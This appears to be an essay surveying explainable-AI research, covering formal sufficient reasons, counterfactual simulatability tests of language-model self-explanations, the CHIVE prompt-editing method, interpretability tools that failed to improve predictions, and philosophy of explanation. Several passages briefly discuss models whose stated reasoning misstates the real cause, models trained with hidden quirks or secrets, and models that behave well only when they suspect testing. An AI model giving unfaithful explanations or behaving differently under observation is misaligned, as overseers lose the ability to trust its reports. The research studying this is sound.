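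Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it, and they prove a guarantee for this procedure. One extra query is enough to find out whether raising x from 2 to 2.5 would lower the output. A harder question is whether any combination of affordable changes would get an applicant the loan. If a share ρ of those combinations would work, n random attempts all fail with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With ρ at 5%, the chance that 59 attempts all fail is less than 5%. If every attempt fails, the investigator can conclude that successful combinations are probably rare, but not that there are none.

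Using the model to answer an applicant's question directly need not take more computation than calculating scores. Sundararajan and colleagues say that Integrated Gradients takes between 20 and 300 calls to the model, and it then reduces the results to one number per feature. Using the same number of calls to answer the applicant's question would usually help her more. She can't make those calls herself if all she has is a letter, so the lender or a regulator would have to make them for her.

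Oh accepts the theorem and similarly concludes that researchers should prefer methods designed for a specific task. Scientists can also test a hypothesis they draw from an unreliable score, as in the pancreas study, but someone who has to act directly on the score doesn't have that safeguard.

### The cost of short explanations with guarantees

Some explanations support a definite inference because of how researchers define them. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study two kinds. A *sufficient reason* is a set S of features that fixes the output, so that whatever values z the other features take,

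f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x).

A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that could reverse the output if they changed while the rest stayed the same. For the applicant who earns 36 and owes 10, income and debt together are a sufficient reason for the refusal. Neither is sufficient alone, because she would qualify with the same income and no debt, or with the same debt and enough income. Each alone is therefore a contrastive reason. From the sufficient reason, she can soundly infer that buying a home would not help.

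As with Sullivan's elimination rule, listing every feature always works, so the hard part is finding a short list. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree. No known algorithm can do it for every tree without becoming impractically slow as trees get larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is thought to be harder still for neural networks. The smallest contrastive reason is easy to find for a decision tree but NP-hard to find for a neural network. These are also worst-case results, so a computer may still solve many small examples quickly.

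In a decision tree, finding a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped is much easier than finding the shortest sufficient reason. But sufficient reasons that allow no exceptions can be very long, so researchers often require only that the features fix the output with high probability. That makes even the easier search NP-hard for trees, because adding a feature can lower the probability. Suppose a lender refuses only people with a large debt and a small income, and that debt and income are independent and each equally likely to be large or small. Three-quarters of applicants are approved. For an approved applicant with a large debt and a large income, fixing the debt alone lowers the probability of approval to a half, and fixing the income as well raises it to 1. A search that adds or removes features one at a time can therefore go wrong.

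Bassan and colleagues show that this problem disappears when the explanation is of the whole model instead of one decision. They average the probability over all cases:

V(S) = E[ Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ].

This is one minus the average Gini impurity of the groups that S creates, the quantity Bastani and colleagues' algorithm used to choose questions for the diabetes tree. Dividing groups further never increases their average impurity, so adding a feature never lowers V. An investigator can start with every feature and discard them one by one, keeping any whose removal would take V below the required level. If she calculates V from a fixed set of records, this takes a manageable time for any model, including a neural network. She can also find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Bassan and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for single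 decisions.

If a sufficient reason is checked only against the records in a dataset, its guarantee covers only those records. Suppose each patient's file included a unique patient number. That number alone would be a perfect sufficient reason, because no two patients in the data share one, so knowing it determines the prediction. But the model might not use the number at all, and nobody could use it to predict what the model would do with a new patient.

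## Testing explanations by what they help an observer predict

Researchers can test an explanation by having someone read it, asking her to predict the model's output for a case it wasn't written for, and then running the model to see if she was right. They use the term *counterfactual simulatability* for how far an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on altered inputs.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said it wasn't. The explanation would therefore give a reader a false belief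 about GPT-4, even though the facts in it were correct.

Their procedure starts with a language model writing about ten related yes/no questions for each explanation. Three people then read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and say which answer these imply to each new question, if any. They may use common sense to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. Finally, the researchers put the new questions to the model and calculate

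precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

where C is the set of questions to which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers, o(x′) is the answer the model gives, and 1[…] counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Precision is therefore one minus the error rate in the definition given earlier. The study also recorded how often readers could infer anything, which was for about 59% of the yes/no questions.

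Precision was 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. Explanations that a model wrote before answering, as step-by-step reasoning, were about as precise as those it wrote afterwards. The test can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected.

The precision of the explanations was almost uncorrelated with how plausible readers found them (a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02), although readers agreed with one another moderately well about plausibility (a correlation of about 0.38). If a company trains a model to write explanations that people approve of, it can't assume that those explanations will also help people predict what the model will do.

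### Why the baseline matters

A precision of 80% is less impressive on yes/no questions than it sounds, because a coin would get half of them right and a sensible reader may do much better than a coin. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well their readers would have done without the explanation. Other researchers, including Hase and Bansal in 2020, had people make predictions twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of the explanation is then

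gain = accuracy with it − accuracy without it.

The loan applicant who earns 36 and owes 10 shows what the baseline adds. If she knows only that the lender refused her, she might assume that it would refuse her whatever she changed. She would be right about one of the four changes in the earlier table, buying a home. Proxy A, read both ways, raises her score to two of the four, a gain of 25 percentage points, while Proxy B lowers it to zero. If most of the questions had been about changes that make no difference, such as moving to the next street, she would have scored well without an explanation, and an explanation could have added little.

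In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the two-stage design with 28 volunteers. They saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer to it, predicted its answer to a related question, and then predicted again after reading its explanation. Their accuracy over 700 questions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 14 correct answers that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

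The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations tended to help when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, and did not help when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations distracted the volunteers. One made a persuasive comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from it that the model would answer that police officers are in danger, although the comparison didn't determine the model's answer.

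The result also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When they added a relevant fact to the original question, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When they had GPT-3.5 write the new question, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%. The explanations were the same in both cases. A reported gain therefore means little without a description of the questions, which should ideally be ones that users are likely to ask.

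Tests on people, such as the one Bastani and colleagues ran with the diabetes tree, are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. Hong and Roth tried this too, and the gains were far larger, at about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But the judges, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one kind of yes/no question, which is below chance and suggests that refusals were counted as errors. Some of the gain may have come from judges guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge matched the person's prediction only about 60% of the time.

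Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 a better stand-in for human readers, since it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But the readers' task was easier for GPT-4 to copy, because they only had to say what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess what a model would do, using whatever they knew about it.

### When the explanation supplies the answer

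Even a real gain doesn't show that the model used the features in the explanation. A second paper by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), illustrates the problem. The researchers had three small language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the model's first answer. Some explanations were the model's own, and others came from a feature-attribution method, which named the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the answer. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

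| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text reworded by another model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

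The same attribution method produced both the sentences and the single words, so an explanation's usefulness depends heavily on how much of the text it quotes. A reader learns almost nothing from "The most important token is 'Arthur'." The choice of sentence also mattered. The sentence the method picked raised accuracy for Llama by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence from the passage.

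However, the published prompts give the judge the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage, so any explanation that quotes the passage also gives the judge facts it needs to answer the second question. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would say 1890. When given the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. A judge with the passage could have noticed the mismatch without the explanation.

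Hong and Roth checked how much of the gain was specific to one model by using each model's reasoning to predict the others. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2. So roughly three-quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model, and the rest may be specific to Llama.

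The size of the gain also depended on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9 for Llama, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9. Deleting a highlighted sentence and asking the question again would be a simpler way to test whether the sentence matters to the model. The researchers would need to show the judge the passage both with and without highlighting to test whether the highlighting helps a reader.

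### Finding causes by editing prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) have an observer read the whole conversation, with or without further help. They check the observer's predictions by editing the prompt and running the model again. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure that finds odd behaviour in language models and identifies what in the prompt causes it.

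CHIVE has four steps:

1. It takes thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each from the model under study.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that another model can use to decide whether a given response shows the behaviour.
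3. The investigator runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt to test a suspected cause, collects another 30 responses and measures how far the rate of the behaviour has moved.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation began with an error that Google's Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

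In further edits, parameter names that suggest limits, "upper" and "lower", produced the error 57% of the time, while "multiplier" and "offset" produced it about 10% of the time. Renaming just one of the two parameters removed most of the errors. The rest of the script made no difference, since Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function alone. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did only lowered the rate to 73%.

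These experiments are good evidence that the parameter names matter, because the error went away when the investigator changed them. They don't show how Gemma processes the names, and Karvonen and colleagues don't claim they do. The investigator's written explanation may also leave out other causes, so the researchers don't treat it as correct. They use only the measured results of the edits to test other methods.

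From each investigation they derive up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and they discard the rest. The gap allows for chance. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses will typically differ by around 13 points even when the edit does nothing. The false claims are plausible, because each tests a cause that the investigator thought worth testing.

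### Three tools for reading a model's internals

The researchers used these claims to test whether three popular tools help an observer predict what a model will do. All three work on *activations*, the numbers a language model calculates internally as it processes each piece of text.

- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label describing what it seems to represent.
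- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary English, about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a free-form description of an activation.

The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and one claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In the conditions with a tool, it could call that tool up to five times before answering. Each call to an activation oracle answered one question about a stretch of the conversation, while each call to either autoencoder covered up to 32 positions in the text. The target models were Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Qwen3-8B. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The AUC is the chance that the observer gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one. The table also includes results for two other observers.

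| What the observer could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any observer's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a setting where the tools would help. They varied the number of calls and of positions per call, ran another model overnight to improve the instructions, and repeated the test on all 4,433 claims about Gemma, including those they had filtered out because the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not recur. Several of the researchers had helped create two of the tools, so they had little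 reason to want this result.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools did change the observer's answer on about a tenth of the claims, but the changes hurt accuracy about as often as they helped. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, while its accuracy on true ones fell from 73% to 63%.

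The researchers think the main problem is that the tools describe what a model is representing but rarely how one thing leads to another. They took 479 edits that had changed Gemma's behaviour and searched the descriptions Opus had requested, looking for any statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. They found one for only 3 edits (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every position in the conversation raised this to only 1.2%.

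The descriptions contained vaguer hints of the suspected cause for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Combining these hints with the predictions Opus had made from the conversation alone raised the AUC by just 0.001, so most of the information in them was apparently already in the conversation.

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions led Opus further from the right answer. Someone using the streaming site Twitch asked Gemma what goals streamers set, without naming a streamer, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known name and that changing the default wouldn't matter. But when the investigator changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing xqc.

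The same kinds of tools have done well in earlier tests where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and ask an investigator to find it. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, for example, the investigator can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for ordinary behaviour, whose cause is usually something in the prompt. The words "max" and "min" are already visible there, so a tool that reports them adds nothing unless it also shows that they caused the error.

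For this kind of question, the tools added nothing to what a very capable observer could work out by reading. The features they reported could still be accurate. Gemma may well have represented xQc as a famous streamer, as the descriptions implied, even though that was not why it chose him. A person who is worse than Opus at reading long conversations might gain more from the tools, or be misled by them more often, but the study did not test people.

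The study has other limits. The observer could read the activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The comparison therefore excluded methods that find out what a component does by changing it. Nobody knows how high a score is possible either, since some edits may have effects that nobody could foresee. The study also covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can edit the prompt can get the answer directly, so the tools would be most valuable where no such check exists, such as in finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. They take their result as a bad sign for such cases, which seems fair, though the evidence is indirect.

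### What models say about themselves

Language models can also explain their own behaviour, and CHIVE found cases where they highlighted the wrong feature. Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* came first in the list, Qwen chose it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the order of the list mattered far more. When the investigator moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 responses. Anyone who believed the reasoning would have expected the move to make no difference.

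Karvonen and colleagues tried to make models better at judging claims about their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of these claims. Both models improved substantially on new claims and did about as well as Opus 4.8 did by reading the same conversation.

To test whether the models had learned to look inside themselves, the researchers trained a Llama model on the claims about Qwen3-8B. It predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen itself did, and swapping the two models gave the same result. The training seems to have taught the models facts about how a model behaves that any other model could have learned.

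The researchers also trained the two Qwen models to explain their behaviour in their own words, and gave the explanations to five observers of varying ability. The explanations helped the weakest observers predict the effects of edits but made the strongest observers' predictions worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A developer who tests explanations only on weak observers might wrongly conclude that they would help strong ones too.

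Mayne and colleagues (2026), however, found that self-explanations did help observers predict a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Mayne's models classified cases described in tables, whereas their own models made odd mistakes in long conversations. If so, self-explanations might work better for a model that assesses loan applications than for a chatbot.

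In many earlier studies, researchers made the task easier by planting the cause themselves. They added a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and checked whether removing it changed the model's answer. This way, they knew which feature an honest explanation should mention, but a model can learn to mention hints without learning anything more general. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to acknowledge a hint in their reasoning only when it had affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method improved scores by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only 2 on general benchmark questions. A good score with planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations will highlight the right features on questions without them.

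### Inputs unlike the training data

CHIVE's edits mostly produce prompts that someone might really have written. People also want to know what a model will do with inputs quite unlike its training data, and an explanation that is faithful on familiar data may not help them predict that. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues found that simplified proxies that fitted a model well on familiar data failed to match it on unfamiliar data.

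An experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, makes it easy to see how badly a proxy can fail. They trained 270 small neural networks to sort strings of brackets into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- *counting*: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones;
- *nesting*: the same is true, and at no point from left to right have more brackets closed than opened.

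The training data contained only strings that satisfy both rules, such as "(())", or neither, such as "())))". The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule at its third bracket.

Suppose one of these networks follows the nesting rule, and somebody explains it with a proxy that counts brackets. The proxy's fidelity on familiar strings is 100%, so no amount of testing on them would reveal that the two follow different rules. On the new strings its fidelity is zero, because the network rejects them all and the proxy accepts them all.

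All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they treated new ones differently. Most either counted brackets or followed the nesting rule. A few appeared to use only the first bracket on new strings, but they must have done something else on familiar ones, because that shortcut gets half of the unacceptable strings wrong.

Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict which rule a network would follow on new strings by studying it only on familiar ones. They looked at its *attention heads*, components that give some symbols more weight than others. In some networks, a head reliably distinguished places where more brackets had closed than opened from all other places. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. This was also true among networks with the same number of layers, so the link was not just due to depth. The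 researchers found a similar pattern in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions.

The researchers then forced the heads to give every symbol equal weight. If the heads carried out the nesting rule, this should have made the networks follow it less often. It did for one type of head, but for the more common type, the networks followed the rule *more* often. The presence of the more common type was a sign that a network followed the rule, even though the head itself made the network follow it less often.

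Someone who highlights such a head can reasonably infer that the network probably follows the nesting rule, but not that disabling the head would weaken the rule. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers without supposing that dyeing someone's hair would change the dose they need. A feature can therefore be worth highlighting for someone who wants to predict a model, even if it would mislead someone trying to repair it.

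But this kind of prediction needs a large group of similar models. Li and colleagues could connect the heads with the rules because they had trained hundreds of networks on the same simple task and knew which rules to look for. A lender with one model has no such group. A link that holds among these networks might also disappear in networks trained differently.

The experiment also shows that testing features by removing them can mislead. Interfering with the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An investigator who had disabled the heads and tried only familiar strings could easily have concluded that the heads didn't matter.

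## Are reliable inferences enough for a good explanation?

Researchers who score explanations by how well readers predict a model's behaviour assume that an explanation is good if it helps people predict. The argument for this view starts from understanding:

1. An explanation is meant to help someone understand something.
2. People understand a thing to the extent that they can correctly say what would happen if something about it were different.
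3. A proxy helps people do this by highlighting certain features of the target.

If all this is true, a proxy is a good explanation to the extent that its highlighted features help people answer what-if questions correctly. Páez, who values simple proxies for what their users can do with them, comes closest to making the whole argument.

### Understanding as getting the answers right

In a 2024 chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that researchers should stop trying to define "explanation". He cites a survey which found that different researchers count sets of rules, decision trees or typical examples as explanations, but don't agree on what makes any of these an explanation. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether a method helps its users understand the model.

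Some explanations have other aims. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) distinguishes explanations that help people form stable generalizations about a model from those that justify using it by describing its place in society. A hospital could explain why it uses a sepsis predictor without mentioning what would change a patient's score, so it would be unfair to judge that explanation by what-if questions. The argument therefore applies only to explanations of how a model behaves, which are the kind people build proxies to provide.

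Páez illustrates the link between understanding and what-if questions with an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which a student knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but not how. In 2019, Páez listed questions that such a student couldn't answer, such as what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. James Woodward had made such questions central to his theory of explanation. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski went further in 2015 and held that understanding something simply is the ability to answer them and to say how one could bring about a different result.

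One advantage of this view is that researchers can test it. Ylikoski points out that we judge people's understanding by what they can do, without guessing at what is in their heads. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who asked people to identify the factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. If the researchers had asked only about the factor, they might have concluded that the rules gave people a good understanding of the system.

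*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods* (2022) proposes instead that an explanation succeeds if nothing the reader later observes contradicts her picture of the model's behaviour. But a reader can avoid contradiction by believing very little. An applicant who concludes only that the lender cares about money will probably never see evidence against that, and she still won't know whether to repay her debt. The paper also warns that readers may fill gaps in an explanation with false assumptions, which is a good reason to ask them about what the explanation leaves out.

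Proxies help by highlighting features, but the highlighted features have to include the relations that the proxy shows between them. Páez argues that people have to grasp how the elements of a model fit together, not only know them separately. Proxy A, for example, uses the right two features, but its separate limits misrepresent how the lender weighs them against each other.

### A perfect copy

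Suppose a lender uses a large neural network to decide on loans, and sends a refused applicant an exact copy that she can run. The copy correctly predicts every decision the network would make, so no explanation could be more reliable. But it doesn't highlight anything, and she may understand no better than before why the lender refused her.

Some philosophers would still say she has an explanation. Páez reports that Adrian Erasmus and colleagues argued in 2021 that listing all of a network's weights and connections, along with the input values, can explain how it classified an image. They held that an explanation remains an explanation however complicated it gets. Páez objects that nobody can relate the weights to the original features. He also says nobody can verify them, because many different settings would produce equally accurate models. This second objection is weak, since the lender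 can open the file and read the weights, even if training could have produced others. The first is much stronger, but it shows only that the list is a bad explanation. Erasmus and colleagues could agree, because they explicitly don't claim that such explanations are good.

The copy is a bad explanation because it leaves all the work to the reader or her computer. For a model with 20 yes/no features, a complete table of answers would have 1,048,576 rows. If only two of the features affect the output, one sentence can give the same answers, and the applicant can remember it and apply it to a new case in her head. An explanation should therefore leave the reader little to remember and little to work out for each answer. She should also be able to answer without running the target or a copy of it.

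Judging explanations by economy alone would favour those that answer hardly any questions. The original invented lender refuses the applicant who earns 36 and owes 10 because she scores 16 and needs 20. The explanation "you would get the loan if you repaid 2" is true and very short. She would reasonably assume that repaying 5 would work too, so it helps her with two of the four changes considered earlier. Proxy A helps with only one if she relies only on its approvals. But her neighbour, who earns 50 and owes 20, learns nothing from the short explanation, while from proxy A he could correctly conclude that reducing his debt to 7 would get him the loan.

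An explanation should therefore also have breadth, meaning that it answers many different questions. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, proposes building a scientific theory of an opaque model for a similar reason, since one theory can serve as a framework for answering different questions. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) points out that people may want to compare models or datasets as well as inputs. For example, an applicant might ask why this year's model refused her when last year's would have approved her. Even a perfectly accurate proxy for this year's model could not answer that by itself.

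### An oracle, and what people can learn from it

Instead of a copy, the lender could offer a website where applicants enter any figures and see what the decision would be. The website would be an oracle, meaning it answers every question correctly without giving reasons.

In 2019, Páez warned against trusting an opaque model "as one trusts a reliable oracle". He worried that a model with a good record might have learned patterns that will not hold in future. This is a reason to doubt the lender's model when it predicts who will repay a loan, but not to doubt the website, which reports what the model would decide and is always right about that.

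The applicant could use the website to find out how much she has to repay. If she tries debts between 0 and 10 in steps of 0.1, halving the remaining range each time, she needs at most seven tries to find that the limit is 8. If her income then rises to 40, she has to start again, and finds a limit of 10. At an income of 44, the limit is 12. She may now notice that every extra 2 of income allows 1 more of debt. If she is right, she can work out the limit for other incomes without the website. She has worked out an explanation herself, using the website's answers as evidence.

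Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can rerun a model can find out what a particular edit does without an explanation. An explanation can still save them many queries and suggest which ones are worth making. It is much more useful to someone who has only a letter and cannot rerun the model. Researchers who want to measure what an explanation adds should therefore have readers answer without rerunning the model, as most of the prediction experiments did.

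Páez's criticism of changing inputs and watching outputs would apply to what the applicant did. In 2019 he called this tinkering and wrote that its generalizations have "a very weak inductive base". He contrasted it with real reasoning about what would have happened, which he said is purely theoretical.

How weak the evidence is depends on how many changes the person tries and how she chooses them. If ten random changes all have the same effect, exceptions could still be common, but if a few thousand do, exceptions are probably rare. Few applicants would try that many changes, but a computer easily could.

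The proxies that Páez recommends depend on the same kind of evidence. Bastani and colleagues also learned about the diabetes forest by induction from its answers, but they used far more cases than the applicant and chose them systematically. Páez takes a more favourable view of tinkering elsewhere in the 2019 paper, where he says that adjusting a lever and watching what happens is a way to begin to understand a system. In a footnote to his later paper on simple proxies, he concedes that developers can use many such results to infer which features matter most. The useful contrast is therefore between a few haphazard changes and many well-planned ones.

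Páez has better evidence for doubting that isolated examples help ordinary users. In van der Waa's experiment, people who saw only examples of what would have changed the system's advice did no better than people who saw no explanation. Páez also cites a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which maps of the important regions in images gave people very limited help in predicting how a network would classify new images. But in both studies, participants saw only what other people or a program had chosen. Someone who can choose which changes to try, as the applicant did on the website, may learn more.

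### Right by luck

A proxy may give correct answers by luck, for example when a bad proxy passes a short test. Suppose a developer builds fifty proxies, each with a 10% error rate, and tests each on 20 questions. Each has about a 12% chance of making no mistakes (0.9²⁰), so about six will get perfect scores. If the developer publishes one of those six, its score will be misleading, but its error rate is still 10%, and a second test would probably show that it makes mistakes. The lucky score is a problem with the test and isn't a reason to stop judging proxies by their actual error rates.

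A lucky guess about the model itself is different. The applicant's cousin, who knows nothing about the lender, might correctly guess that it subtracts twice the debt from the income and requires the result to be at least 20. Knowing more about the lender couldn't improve his explanation. The applicant would still be foolish to rely on it until someone had checked it, but after that it wouldn't matter that the cousin had guessed.

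Luck is most troublesome when a proxy's answers are correct only because of circumstances that may change. For example, the bracket-counting proxy matched a nesting network perfectly on familiar strings, but not on unfamiliar ones.

Schuster and Boge (2025) would reject the bracket-counting proxy because they hold that a trustworthy explanation has to reflect the processes behind a model's predictions. But their criterion could also exclude proxy A, even though its approvals are provably always correct, because nothing in the lender's calculation corresponds to its separate limits. I think the problem with the bracket-counting proxy is that we have no good reason to expect its success to continue. Knowing how the target works often gives us the best reason, but a proof or a demanding set of tests can also be enough.

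### Putting explanations to the test

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that explainable AI researchers should test explanations as rigorously as other scientists do. They cite the philosopher Heather Douglas, who expects a scientific explanation to lead to new predictions that generally succeed. An explanation that leads to no predictions, or whose predictions quickly fail, is no better than a "just-so" story, like some stories about how an animal evolved its features.

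Their demand answers the problem of luck well if a lucky proxy would probably fail the tests. An investigator would learn nothing new about the bracket-counting proxy from additional familiar strings, but a single string on which counting and nesting disagree would expose it. The best tests are therefore those for which the explanation and its most plausible rivals lead to different predictions.

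Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in using models to learn about the world. In their case study, an explanation method identified parts of molecules that a model used to predict whether a compound would act on two biological targets or only one. This suggested the hypothesis that structures found in caffeine and coumarin cause compounds to act on both. Boge and Mosig note that the hypothesis needs experimental testing, and the support they report comes from a literature search. Published results that played no part in forming a hypothesis count in its favour, but successfully predicting an unknown result would be stronger evidence. An explanation of the model itself would be much easier to test.

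A claim that a proxy is right 95% of the time can be true even if the proxy sometimes fails, so someone has to decide how many failures would justify rejecting the claim. Boge and Mosig think this threshold can reasonably vary. They cite particle physicists, who raised theirs from three standard deviations to five because some effects had not held up. If there is no real effect, chance will produce a result at least three standard deviations above expectation about once in 740 tries, and at least five above about once in 3.5 million. Boge and Mosig add that the consequences of a mistake should also influence the choice of threshold.

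### True explanations that do not help

An explanation could also be good without helping anyone draw correct conclusions. Suppose the lender sends an applicant the full technical report on its model. The report is accurate, and the lender's analyst could use it to answer any question about the model, but the applicant can't follow it. The report seems to be a good explanation for the analyst and a bad one for the applicant.

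Judging the report by the answers that particular readers get makes its quality depend on the audience, but doesn't make it a matter of opinion. Räz thinks some dependence on the audience is useful or even necessary, though he regards extreme dependence as a threat to the objectivity of explanations. The dependence here is not extreme. Whether the applicant can correctly say what would happen if she repaid 5 depends on who she is, but she may feel that she understands the report perfectly and still get the answer wrong.

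An explanation can also be useless in the sense that its reader can't act on it. Suppose an explanation shows that a model gave a prisoner a worse score because he was very young when he first offended, which he can't change. Páez notes that the developers of one influential method wanted explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand", and by that measure this one fails. But the prisoner can correctly infer that someone with the same record who had started later would have received a better score. The explanation therefore still supports correct answers to what-if questions, which can be about things nobody can change.

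Unpredictable models are a harder case. Suppose the lender now approves everyone who scores above 25, refuses everyone below 15, and draws lots for the rest, with even odds. It tells the applicant who scored 16 that she lost the draw. This explanation is true and complete, but if she applies again with the same figures, she can't predict the result any better than by tossing a coin. She can still work out that repaying 2 would raise her score to 20 and leave her odds unchanged, while repaying 5 would raise it to 26 and guarantee the loan. Testing her only on individual results would miss some of what she had learned. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by judging their edits on how often a behaviour occurred.

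A model can be unpredictable even if nothing in it is random. Suppose a model takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops anything before the decimal point. It does this 30 times, then approves the case if the result is at least 0.5. Each doubling also doubles any error in the starting number, so an error of one billionth grows by a factor of 2³⁰, to more than 1. Someone who knows the rule but knows the starting number only to the nearest billionth can't predict the decision. She can still correctly infer that the model approves about half of all possible numbers, and that two people with nearly identical numbers will often get different decisions. These inferences are a good answer to someone who asks why the model refused him and approved a person with almost the same number.

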